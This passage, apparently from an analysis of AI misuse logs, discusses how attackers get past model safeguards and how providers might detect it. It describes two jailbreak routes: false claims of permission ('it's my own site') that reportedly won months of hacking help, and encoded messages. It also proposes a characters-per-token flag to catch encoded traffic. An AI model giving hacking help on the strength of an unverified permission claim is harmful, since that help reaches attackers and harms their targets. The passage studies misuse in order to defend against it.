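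Even for hacking, the logs show only what attackers needed to do, and other methods might also have worked. Encoding makes long projects awkward, since the user has to encode each message and may get worse answers. A person who can get months of help by writing "it's my own site" has no reason to encode anything. If developers made false claims of permission less effective, some attackers might turn to encodings, though switching to an uncensored model would often be easier.

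Companies that run the models have better data because they can examine all their users' traffic, not just that of users who leave files exposed. A measure that takes little compute, such as characters per token, could flag messages that look encoded, and people could check a sample to separate attacks from puzzles and programming. A count made this way would still miss codes made of ordinary words and anyone who runs an open model at home.
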